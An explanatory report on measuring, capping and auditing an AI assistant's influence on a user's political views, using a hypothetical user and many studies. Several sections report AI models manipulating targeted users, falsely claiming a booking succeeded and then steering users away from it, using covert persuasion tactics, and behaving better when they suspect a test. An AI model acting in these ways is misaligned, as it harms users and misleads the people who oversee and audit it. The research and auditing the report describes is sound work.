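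Historical accounts of autonomy look at how a person came to want something. Earlier theories, by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, focused on whether people endorse their own desires. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, credits the philosopher John Christman with also considering how people acquire them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of influences that inhibit it.

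This test suits Maya better than asking whether she likes where she ended up. Someone could show her the budget summary, the rent forecast and the count of 39 points for the measure and 21 against, and ask whether she would have objected at the time. She might accept the summary and object to the slant. The size of her shift wouldn't matter, so the test supports limits on the means of influence more than a cap. In *The Politics of Persons*, a later book, Christman asks whether sustained reflection would leave people alienated from the way they live, a test they can pass without ever having questioned their deepest commitments.

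Both versions rely heavily on the user's self-knowledge and judgment. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considers the objection that such accounts assume more self-knowledge than most people have. The objection seems serious, given that the students misremembered their earlier views on spanking. An assistant that had spent months agreeing with Maya might also have weakened the judgment she would need to assess its influence.

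*Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* argues that a desire is autonomous if the person has engaged with it in the right way, wherever it came from. Maya's 12 points could have come entirely from her assistant and still be hers if she had since tested them against the voter guide and argued about them with her brother-in-law. A cap would count the points whether or not she had done this. The paper's view seems closer than a focus on origins to how people treat views they got from a teacher or a parent.

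A tracker that stores only numbers can't apply any of these tests. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of preferences doesn't record the reasons behind them. A person who ranks career above relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use richer models of people's values, which could distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. They describe this work as mostly theoretical so far.

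## Whether one user's shift can be measured

With no assistant as the baseline, the cumulative influence on Maya's support for the ballot measure can be written as

influence = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

where *Y*(1) is her actual support in September and *Y*(0) is her support without the assistant. Nobody can observe both, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. It isn't always serious. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, point out that when a skydiver survives a jump with a parachute, we can be fairly sure what would have happened without one. Opinions are much harder to guess. A tracker could try asking Maya, reading her chats, simulating her or comparing groups of users.

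### Asking the user

The easiest method is to ask Maya whether the assistant has made her more or less supportive of the measure. Pollsters often ask questions like this, but Graham and Coppock's main finding is that the answers are often wrong about even the direction of an effect. In 2017, a poll asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock argue that people use such questions to say how much they support someone, so many of these voters probably meant that they supported him anyway. A later note, *Errata*, corrects four mistakes in their paper but doesn't change the main finding.

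Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they think now, and then how they would have answered if they hadn't known a particular fact. In 2019, they asked about 4,000 Americans both questions about the impeachment of Donald Trump, and 72% gave the same answer to each. Maya's assistant could ask how she would feel about the measure if they had never discussed it. Her reply would still be only her belief about the assistant's influence. It is also much harder to imagine never having had 30 conversations than never having seen one news story, particularly for someone who may misremember what she thought in March.

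The assistant could avoid these problems by asking only how much she supports the measure, once in March and again in September. The difference between her answers is the observed change, which includes the effects of news and friends. The wording has to stay the same, because small differences can change her answer. In one survey, 85% of people said they would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, but 45% said so when it began with the risk of violence.

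The measured shift also depends on which question is used. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, the one-sided assistant reduced agreement that heavy use harms young people by 0.18 SD. Support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.05 SD, which was within the margin of error, so a tracker that measured support for the ban would have found almost no shift.

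Asking can also change the answer. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Maya might say 40 again to seem consistent, or read up on the measure because the assistant keeps mentioning it. If she raises a subject only once, the tracker has no second answer to compare with the first. If the assistant gives its opinion before she gives hers, it may already have influenced her first answer.

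### How noisy one person's answers are

People often answer the same question differently when nothing has happened in between. Suppose a group answers twice, the answers have a spread of 1 SD each time, and the correlation between the two rounds is *r*. The differences between people's first and second answers then have a spread of

√(2 × (1 − *r*))

If *r* is 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, the spread is about 0.63 SD, or 16 points on Maya's scale. To detect an average shift of *δ*, a researcher needs roughly this many independent before-and-after pairs:

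*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − *r*) / *δ*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). The table applies the formula to the two main effects that Velez and colleagues found, 0.36 SD for an open conversation and 0.034 SD for eight weeks of covert persuasion.

| Answers compared | Correlation | Spread of differences (SD) | Pairs to detect 0.36 SD | Pairs to detect 0.034 SD |
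|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.80 | 0.63 | 24 | 2,700 |
| American social attitudes, two weeks apart | 0.76 | 0.69 | 29 | 3,260 |
| Attitude to risk, Berlin sample | 0.54 | 0.96 | 56 | 6,250 |
| Attitude to financial risk, US, two years apart | 0.47 | 1.03 | 64 | 7,200 |

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 Americans the same survey twice and reported the 0.76 in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The two lower figures come from *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026). In that paper's American sample, 41% of people chose a different answer, out of four, the second time, although the 2008 financial crisis happened in between and some of the change was real.

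Maya provides one pair of measurements. With a correlation of 0.76, a tracker would have about an 8% chance of detecting a shift of 0.36 SD in her. It would also raise many false alarms. Even if an assistant had no influence on anyone and the tracker knew exactly how far the average person had drifted, about 56% of users would still appear to have passed a 10-point cap in one direction or the other, because a spread of 0.69 SD is 17 points on Maya's scale. Her estimate would be 12 points, give or take 17, which is much less certain than the range of 2 to 22 in her imagined record.

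The user could provide 29 pairs if the tracker followed her views on 29 subjects. But the result would be the assistant's average influence on her across all 29 subjects, and her views on rents, taxes and housing don't change independently.

Asking about the same subject many times would help more, because most changes in people's answers don't last. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed 536 sets of answers from an American survey of the same people, taken three times about two years apart. In 71% of cases, the best fit was a model in which each person has a settled view and departs from it only temporarily. A model in which changes persist fitted best in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

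Telling a temporary departure from a lasting change takes at least three answers. If Maya says 40, then 58, then 42, the 58 was probably temporary, whereas 40, 58 and 57 would suggest a lasting change. If the temporary departures are independent, averaging *k* answers before and *k* answers after divides the spread by √*k*, so four answers on each side would reduce it from 17 points to 9. Detecting a 10-point change with 80% power would take about 24 answers on each side, and Maya would have to give the first 24 before she had ever discussed the measure with the assistant.

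Even that would measure only the observed change. If lasting natural drift varies between people by 10 points, as assumed earlier, collecting more answers will not remove that uncertainty, and the assistant's influence would have to reach about 28 points before a tracker could reliably detect it. Drift may be much smaller on subjects where people have settled views, as Vaisey and Kiley's results suggest, but it could easily be larger for a new ballot measure that few people had thought about in March.

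### Inferring views from conversations

A tracker that read Maya's chats wouldn't need to ask her questions. Language models can often guess people's politics from what they write. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts from Reddit and the debating site Debate.org, and asked it whether each author was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored its guesses with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect guessing 1.

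| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A user's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The last two rows combine the model's most confident guesses. Newer models would probably do better, but these authors were fairly easy cases. The Reddit users, for example, had written popular comments in a party's own community.

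A party label is also the wrong thing to track, since Maya's view of a housing measure could go from 40 to 58 without her changing party. The models relied partly on cultural clues, such as mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla. A tracker that inferred her view from clues like these would probably produce the same estimate in March and September, however much her view had changed.

Many chats contain no useful clues to the user's views. When Jain and colleagues had chatbots describe students' political views, a chatbot in one sample reply inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from an interest in accurate data. In another reply, a chatbot more sensibly said it couldn't tell because the student had never mentioned politics.

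Following a change of opinion over time is a harder task. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested it with 2,400 scripted histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. The fictional users' views on health, politics, personal values and products sometimes changed and sometimes stayed the same. Human annotators rated those views after every session, and seven models tried to estimate them. For sessions in which new evidence had changed the user's mind, the main score was

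1 − (error in the model's estimate) / (size of the real change)

GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.83 when it was given the current session and the five most relevant earlier ones, and 0.71 when it was given only the current one. With the earlier sessions, it scored 0.76 on politics, so its error was typically about a quarter of the change. A tracker that did equally well with Maya would misjudge her 18-point change by about 4 points.

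This result is encouraging, especially since the models date from 2024. But the scripts had to reveal each user's views clearly enough for annotators to rate them, and real chats often don't. The scripts were also fixed in advance, so the tested models couldn't have influenced the users. A good score shows that a model can follow a change in a user's views, but not that it can work out what caused the change.

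BeliefShift has another score meant to show whether a model resists drifting when there is no new evidence, but its formula doesn't measure this. The formula compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's real change, so if the user's view stays exactly the same, the model gets a perfect score whatever it does. Myakala and colleagues conclude that the models best at following real changes are poor at resisting drift, but that conclusion depends heavily on this score.

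### Simulating the user without the assistant

A developer could also try to estimate *Y*(0) directly, by having a model play a version of Maya who never used the assistant. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each participant's two-hour interview and some of their survey answers, and asked it to predict the rest. It was right 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

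These predictions are impressive, but a tracker has to be more precise. On questions with ordered answers, they correlated with people's real answers at 0.64. The typical error is then √(1 − 0.64²), or about 0.77 SD, which is 19 points on Maya's scale. Her own answer from two weeks earlier would be a better predictor, with an error of about 16 points.

The simulation also needs information from before the assistant influenced Maya. If the developer built her profile from her September chats, the simulation would already reflect the assistant's arguments. If the developer used her views from March, the model would have to estimate how six months of news and neighbours would have affected her. Park and colleagues found that simulations of people tend to exaggerate the effects of experiments, and that adding the interviews and surveys removed only about half of the exaggeration seen when a model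 was given only demographics.

Another approach is to simulate how Maya would respond to the assistant's messages. Moore and colleagues studied this with PersuasionTrace, a system that records people's beliefs during a conversation. GPT-5 tried to change participants' minds, and the participants rated their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. About half moved by only 4 points on a 100-point scale. The others moved by 44 points on average, shifting a lot early on and then moving part of the way back.

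The researchers then built a simulated person with a small network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the claim that social media makes people stupid. Software splits each message into arguments, strengthens or weakens the beliefs they bear on, updates the network and writes a reply.

Moore and colleagues compared this artificial person's beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views. The average error was about 14 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the same as the error of about 15 points when they used another real person with similar starting views as the prediction. Both errors are larger than the 12 points a tracker would need to detect in Maya. The researchers call this a pilot result, since it covers 76 people and one claim.

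Ordinary language models playing the person were almost as accurate on that test, but their simulated opinions moved further when the persuader merely kept asserting that a claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued about it. In one case, a simulated person's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 points to 92 after repeated assertion, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. A tracker that relied on such a model might wrongly attribute Maya's shift to whichever message sounded most certain.

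### When the measuring model changes too

If a language model reads Maya's chats, it has to judge them by the same standard in September as in March. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that models' stated views can shift as text builds up in their prompts. They asked models for their views on an issue, had them debate another model or read long documents, and then asked again.

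| Model | Stated views changed after debate | Stated views changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% |

The debates lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading was about politics. The opposing model was trying to win the debate, so these figures are probably higher than an ordinary chat would produce. When GPT-5 did its own research on a political topic, only 1.7% of its stated views changed. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that even without a determined opponent, the positions of ten models changed with the user's choice of words, the assumptions in a question and the user's declared ideology.

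Both studies measured the models' own positions, so they don't prove that a model's reading of someone else's opinion would also shift, but the risk is obvious. Suppose the tracker rates a doubtful message from Maya at 40 in March, but after months of her chats it would rate the same message at 47. It would then report a 7-point change even if she had written the same thing both times. A developer could reduce this risk by having one fixed version of a model rate the old and new messages together, in random order and without dates or the rest of her history.

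### Comparing groups of users

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, but it gives an average instead of a figure for Maya. Suppose a developer randomly gives users one of two versions of an assistant and asks everyone the same questions. The news, the wording and the act of being asked should then affect both groups about equally, so the difference between their average views estimates the influence of one version relative to the other.

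Velez and colleagues estimated their covert effect by comparing 1,154 people with 1,412 others. The standard error was 0.018 SD, less than half a point on Maya's scale. That figure also shows how unpredictable individuals were:

0.018 / √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.45 SD

The researchers couldn't explain all of the spread in people's final views, even though they had up to six earlier answers from each person and asked three questions at the end. The unexplained spread is about 11 points on Maya's scale. So the data that measured the average effect to within about 1 point would leave the effect on any one participant uncertain by about 22 points. An assistant would have to move one person by about 32 points before a tracker with equally good data could reliably detect the shift.

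Small average effects still require large groups. The figure of 2,700 pairs in the earlier table holds only if natural drift averages zero. Using a comparison group removes the need for that assumption but adds noise. With a spread of 0.45 SD, detecting an effect of 0.034 SD then takes about 2,800 people in each group. That would be expensive for most academic researchers but easy for a company with millions of users.

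People in the two groups can still influence each other. If Maya repeats her assistant's arguments to a neighbour in the other group, both groups' views shift and the comparison understates the effect. A company would also struggle to create a group with no assistant, because people could use a competitor's. It can compare two versions of its own assistant much more easily, but might miss any influence the two versions share.

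The average shift may also be far from most people's actual shifts. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the average was about 23 points, but it combined people who barely moved with people who moved a lot. A tracker that assigned everyone a 23-point shift would typically be off by about 20 points. The method used to sort people into these two groups would have found two groups in almost any data, but the differences between people were clearly large.

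### Trackers that could work

None of these methods could enforce a 10-point cap on Maya with reasonable accuracy unless she answered the same question dozens of times, but a developer could build a less ambitious system.

Measuring a new model's average influence across users would be the most reliable option. The developer could test the model on a few thousand consenting users before releasing it widely, and check the results for different kinds of users separately.

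A tracker for individual users could look for very large shifts on subjects they discuss often. If Maya asked it to track her view of the ballot measure, it could ask her the same question every week or two and tell her if her answers had moved by 30 points or more and stayed there. It should describe this only as a change in her view, because it couldn't measure how much of the change the assistant had caused. The tracker would miss Maya's 12-point shift, but it might help someone who was becoming steadily more convinced that his neighbours were spying on him.

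The developer could also measure how one-sided the assistant's answers are. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit that changes what an assistant remembers about a user, keeps the question and the available search results the same, and checks whether the assistant cites different publishers or favours sources on one party's side. The developer could also run Maya's own questions with and without her memory, as the Princeton researchers did with theirs, and observe both results, which it can't do with her two possible Septembers.

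One-sidedness is a poor guide to how far Maya's view has moved, though, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed. A limit on one-sidedness would restrict how the assistant behaves towards her, so it would be closer to a rule about methods than to a cap on influence.

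## How self-limiting behaviour could be trained and audited

A tracker can't measure one person's shift precisely enough to enforce a 10-point cap, but training may not need that precision. Training adjusts a model over many thousands of conversations, so even a rough estimate of influence could be enough to train an assistant to influence users less. Researchers have tried something similar with recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show people.

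### A method from recommender systems

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that before releasing a new recommender, a company should estimate how it would change users' preferences. They also describe how to train the recommender to avoid causing unwanted changes.

The first step is to learn how preferences change. A model takes in past records of what a recommender offered each person and what the person picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model estimates them, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a prediction of the next pick. Training improves the estimates until the predictions fit the records.

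The model can then simulate a user. The new recommender offers the simulated user a list, it picks an item, its preferences change slightly, and the cycle repeats. After many such runs, the company can see how the recommender would change people's preferences.

Next, the company has to say which preference shifts are safe. Carroll and colleagues use two standards: the user's initial preferences, and how those preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers use to approximate natural drift.

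Finally, they penalise the excess. A recommender usually earns its score from engagement, meaning how much users value the items they pick. The new score adds up three values for the same items:

score = value to users as they are now + value by their initial preferences + value by their natural preferences

If a recommender turns people into fans of something they used to dislike, it gains on the first term and loses on the other two. The table gives average totals for simulated users over ten rounds.

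| Recommender | Value to users as they are now | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty cost about 30% of engagement. The higher sum is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was trying to maximise exactly that.

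No company has direct access to users' preferences, so the method also needs to work with a learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained both far-sighted recommenders on such a model, the penalised one still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm from the worse one. A developer could use such a model to choose between two versions of a system, but shouldn't rely on it to certify that either is within a limit.

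The users in this experiment were all simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by changing them. Real users may be much harder to model.

### What changes in open conversation

A recommender offers a list and records a click, but an assistant and its user exchange free text, so no simple formula links Maya's opinions to what she does next. The developer would need a model to infer her views from her messages, with all the difficulties that involves.

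The random baseline doesn't carry over either, because random answers would be useless, whereas random videos are at least watchable. The comparison would have to be with people who use the assistant without memory or don't use it at all. The penalty would also have to allow for influence that comes from giving facts. Otherwise, the assistant would be penalised for correcting what Maya read about the library.

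Predicting how much a conversation will shift a user's views may be the biggest obstacle. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a dataset built from conversations in which 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to invest more money. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

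Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second. The best predictions correlated at 0.46 with the real shifts and were typically off by 20 points. The shifts had a spread of about 22 points, so guessing the average shift for everybody would have been nearly as accurate. Giving the models a profile of the participant didn't consistently help. Newer models may predict better, but a training penalty that relied on predictions like these would often penalise the wrong conversation.

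### Written principles

The easiest option is to add a principle to the document that a developer already uses in training. The principle might be that the assistant should be careful about greatly changing a user's view on a contested question over many conversations.

A model can't follow that principle without an estimate of how far it has moved the user. In session 26, Maya's assistant is given her question and some notes, and neither contains such an estimate. Training can still teach it useful habits, such as mentioning the best opposing argument or asking what she has read elsewhere. But if it can't distinguish a user it has moved 2 points from one it has moved 12, it has to be equally cautious with both. The likely result is a bland assistant that hedges on every contested question for every user.

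### Rewarding restraint over simulated relationships

A developer could instead train on whole relationships. One model would play Maya through 30 sessions with the assistant, while a copy of her lived through the same simulated months without it. At the end, the assistant would receive

reward = helpfulness − *λ* × max(0, |*v* − *v*′| − 10)

where *v* and *v*′ are the two Mayas' final levels of support and *λ* is the price of each point over the cap. Because the copy provides the baseline, the formula also penalises entrenchment.

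The value of *λ* determines whether the assistant becomes bland. Suppose a full account of the budget earns 8 for helpfulness but takes Maya 3 points past the cap, while a vague account earns 5 and keeps her within it. The full account wins 6.5 to 5 when *λ* is 0.5, but loses 2 to 5 when *λ* is 2, so the assistant learns to be vague at the higher setting. Grading answers separately for accuracy and completeness would help, but the developer would then have to decide how much completeness is worth a point of influence.

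Simulated users may also respond to the wrong things. In the PersuasionTrace experiments, repetition alone persuaded them more than GPT-5's arguments did. An assistant trained on such users would learn to avoid repetition but might argue as hard as before. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report that a model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

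Influence could also move to topics that nobody measures. If the reward penalises influence only on the ballot measure, the assistant could stay within the cap and still lower Maya's trust in the town council. Training will favour whichever changes go unpenalised if the reward also includes users' approval and changing people's views wins approval. A penalty alone doesn't cause this shift.

### Models that learn whom to please

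Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and users told it about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the desire.

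Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from background details in the prompt. It encouraged them and gave the others appropriate advice. Persistent memory gives a model the same kind of details. A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but an assistant with memory may have a great deal about the person who will rate its answer.

Williams and colleagues found that the usual remedies did poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used written principles, and none was clearly best.

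Something close to the worry about unmeasured topics happened in another setting, where an assistant's booking tool failed and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip so that the failed booking never came up.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models were small by today's standards, although larger Gemma 2 models behaved similarly. The experiments still suggest a weakness in any trained cap. If an assistant is trained to score well on the tracker's estimate, it might learn to restrain itself only with users whose shifts in opinion the tracker can detect. People who seldom state their opinions would then get less protection.

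### Consistent answers with and without memory

A developer can avoid estimating Maya's views altogether by training the assistant to answer her as it would answer a stranger. *Position* (2026), which makes the case for training models to be consistent, describes sycophancy as a failure of this condition:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a question, *f* is the model's answer, and *g* adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion. For Maya, *x* might be "What would the measure do to rents?", and *g* might add a memory that she doubts the measure.

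*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested a wrong one. In the simpler method, the model answers the plain question, and the developer then trains it to give that answer when the wrong suggestion is added. The other method trains the model's internal activity to be similar in both cases. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. The users' opinions were in the question, not in a stored memory, so applying the methods to memory would be a new but natural use.

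Full consistency would be a mistake because some memories should change the answer. Ignoring a user's peanut allergy, for example, would be dangerous. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much, and their results give some reason for concern. When they used the simpler method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

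Removing false memories wouldn't solve the problem either. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with only accurate, relevant memories. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% without them to 77.3% with them, and every newly wrong answer followed the memory. In the paper's example, an assistant should use the fact that a user is a cardiologist to explain a new guideline in technical terms, but it shouldn't recommend the cardiologist's preferred treatment when the patient's results favour another.

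Ning and colleagues therefore have the model write an instruction for each memory, stating what that memory may and may not affect, and then check the answer against these instructions. Consistency training could teach the assistant the same distinction, so that it keeps its conclusions and the balance of its evidence the same for Maya as for a stranger, while adapting the wording and examples to her.

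The method also assumes that the stranger's answer is good. If the model already flatters strangers, training it to be consistent may strengthen the habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same methods suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) but made models more sycophantic. The suggested reason is that sycophancy was already much more uniform.

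Developers may be able to get some of the benefit without retraining the model. Bensal and colleagues found that memory notes often keep a user's mistake and drop the correction. They substantially reduced sycophancy by changing what the memory system stores. Keeping the assistant's replies, or a summary of the conversation, preserves the correction.

Consistency training doesn't cap an assistant's influence on a user, because it removes only the influence that comes from knowing her. An assistant that argues for the ballot measure with everyone is consistent, and it can still shift Maya's view by 12 points.

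### A tracker outside the model

The developer could also leave the assistant's training unchanged and run the tracker as separate software. It would ask Maya for her view now and then, read the chats she agreed to share, and add an instruction to the assistant's prompt when she reached her limit.

This makes the tracker easier to inspect. An auditor could test it on conversations where researchers know how far people's views moved, such as those in PUPPET, and the developer could replace it without retraining the assistant. The assistant would also have no score to optimize, as long as the developer never used the tracker's estimates as a reward. The developer might find that hard to avoid, since the estimates would be an obvious source of training data.

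With a typical error of 20 points, the tracker would probably restrain the assistant with many users it had hardly influenced and fail to restrain it with others it had influenced a lot. Looking for manipulative language instead wouldn't fix this. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from existing detection tools on their conversations, and only one correlated significantly with the size of people's shifts, at 0.14.

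### What existing tests measure

Three recent evaluations come close to what an auditor would need.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench | Six behaviours that support people's control over their lives | Simulated users | One message |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation | Manipulative tactics, and changes in belief and behaviour | 10,101 people | One conversation |
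| PUPPET | Changes in belief after advice, some of it with a hidden aim | 1,035 people | One conversation |

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on behaviours such as correcting misinformation that the user didn't ask about and leaving important life decisions to the user. Each model received 500 simulated messages per behaviour, and another model scored the replies. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting the user's values. The values test used deliberately odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, so its result is weak evidence of how models treat political values.

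The scores also changed sharply between generations of models. Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on keeping appropriate social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the tests with every release. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise the scores, and they want future tests to cover several sessions.

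Google DeepMind's evaluation covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when Akbulut and colleagues told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model changed more minds than the cards did under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two sets.

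Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief. Reducing such tactics would make an assistant more honest but not necessarily less influential, so a rule about which tactics it may use and a cap on its influence need separate tests. Results also differed by subject and country, so a model that passes on health questions in Britain could fail on finance in India.

All three evaluations stop too early to test a cap. An assistant with a new user has used none of its allowance, so it should behave exactly like one without a cap. A single session also can't show whether influence fades, whether users come to trust the assistant more, or how months of memories affect its answers. An auditor could load an invented history of 25 sessions and check that the cap takes effect in the next one. That would test the software, but not whether the cap limits how much anyone's views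 change.

### An audit in steps

A proper audit would follow real people for months. The developer would recruit users who consent to a study and randomly give each of them one of three versions of the assistant. Suppose each group's average support for a proposal six months later is as follows.

| Version of the assistant | Average support after six months |
|---|---|
| Memory and cap | 52 |
| Memory, no cap | 55 |
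| No memory, no cap | 53 |

In this example, memory raised support by 2 points and the cap lowered it by 3. To estimate the influence that all three versions share, the auditor could pay a fourth group to avoid AI assistants.

The auditor should compare everyone in each group, including people who never reached the cap. People who reached the cap were probably easier to influence, so comparing only them with an ordinary group would be misleading.

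An outside organisation would ask the questions, away from the assistant. Some questions should cover topics that the developer doesn't know about in advance. If answers on those topics shifted more in the capped group, that would suggest that influence had moved to unmeasured topics. Participants should also take a short quiz on the facts of the proposal. If the capped group scores lower, the cap has made the assistant less informative.

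The next test is whether memory shifts people's political views in a common direction. Suppose the auditor compares a version of the assistant with memory to the no-memory version on 40 political proposals, using different people for each proposal. If memory has no overall political slant, about 20 proposals should shift to the left and 20 to the right, and a split of 27 to 13 or wider would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The auditor should also check whether people moved towards the side they already favoured, since those shifts to the left and right cancel out in an average.

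Averages would also hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant moves 2% of its users by 20 points and doesn't move the rest, the average shift is only 0.4 points, and detecting it would take over 12,000 people in each group. The auditor should therefore compare how many people in each group moved by a large amount and, with those people's permission, read their conversations.

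Outsiders can do some of this without the developer's help, as the Princeton researchers did with their browser extension. But only the developer can switch off a cap or assign versions at random. The developer may also have the most revealing test prompts. Williams and colleagues found that other models could detect overt harm in replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, while public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it. An auditor therefore needs some access to the training prompts as well as the results.

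The developer should publish its thresholds before the study starts, and say what it will do if a model fails. It might promise to withhold any version that shifts average opinion on a contested question by more than 1 point compared with the no-memory version. A model should pass only if the whole margin of error lies within the threshold. Suppose the estimated shift is 0.3 points. With 1,200 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.9 points either way, so the true shift could be 1.2 points and the model would fail. With about 11,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points and the model would pass. If a model could pass whenever the study found no significant shift, a company could get it through by running a small study.

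### Models that suspect a test

An assistant might show restraint during an audit and less afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the results indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. That could make a drop in restraint after an audit harder to catch.

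An audit may not show how a model normally behaves if the model recognises the test and acts differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of audit transcripts had internal signs linking Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

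A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task unrelated to persuasion. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, so the result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on written principles.

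Invented users and histories might lead a model to detect that it is being tested. A randomised study of ordinary use carries less of this risk, since Maya's questions about rents would look the same whether or not she had joined. She might still mention the study, and the assistant might remember it. The auditor should ask participants not to mention the study to the assistant, and search the stored memories for any sign that they did.

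### Developers' incentives

A developer has several commercial reasons not to do any of this. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free, that training on it can make a product more popular, and that it helps companies tailor answers to each person. A cap works against some of these benefits and might reduce engagement. The penalised recommender lost 30% of its engagement, although a chatbot's loss could be much smaller or larger.

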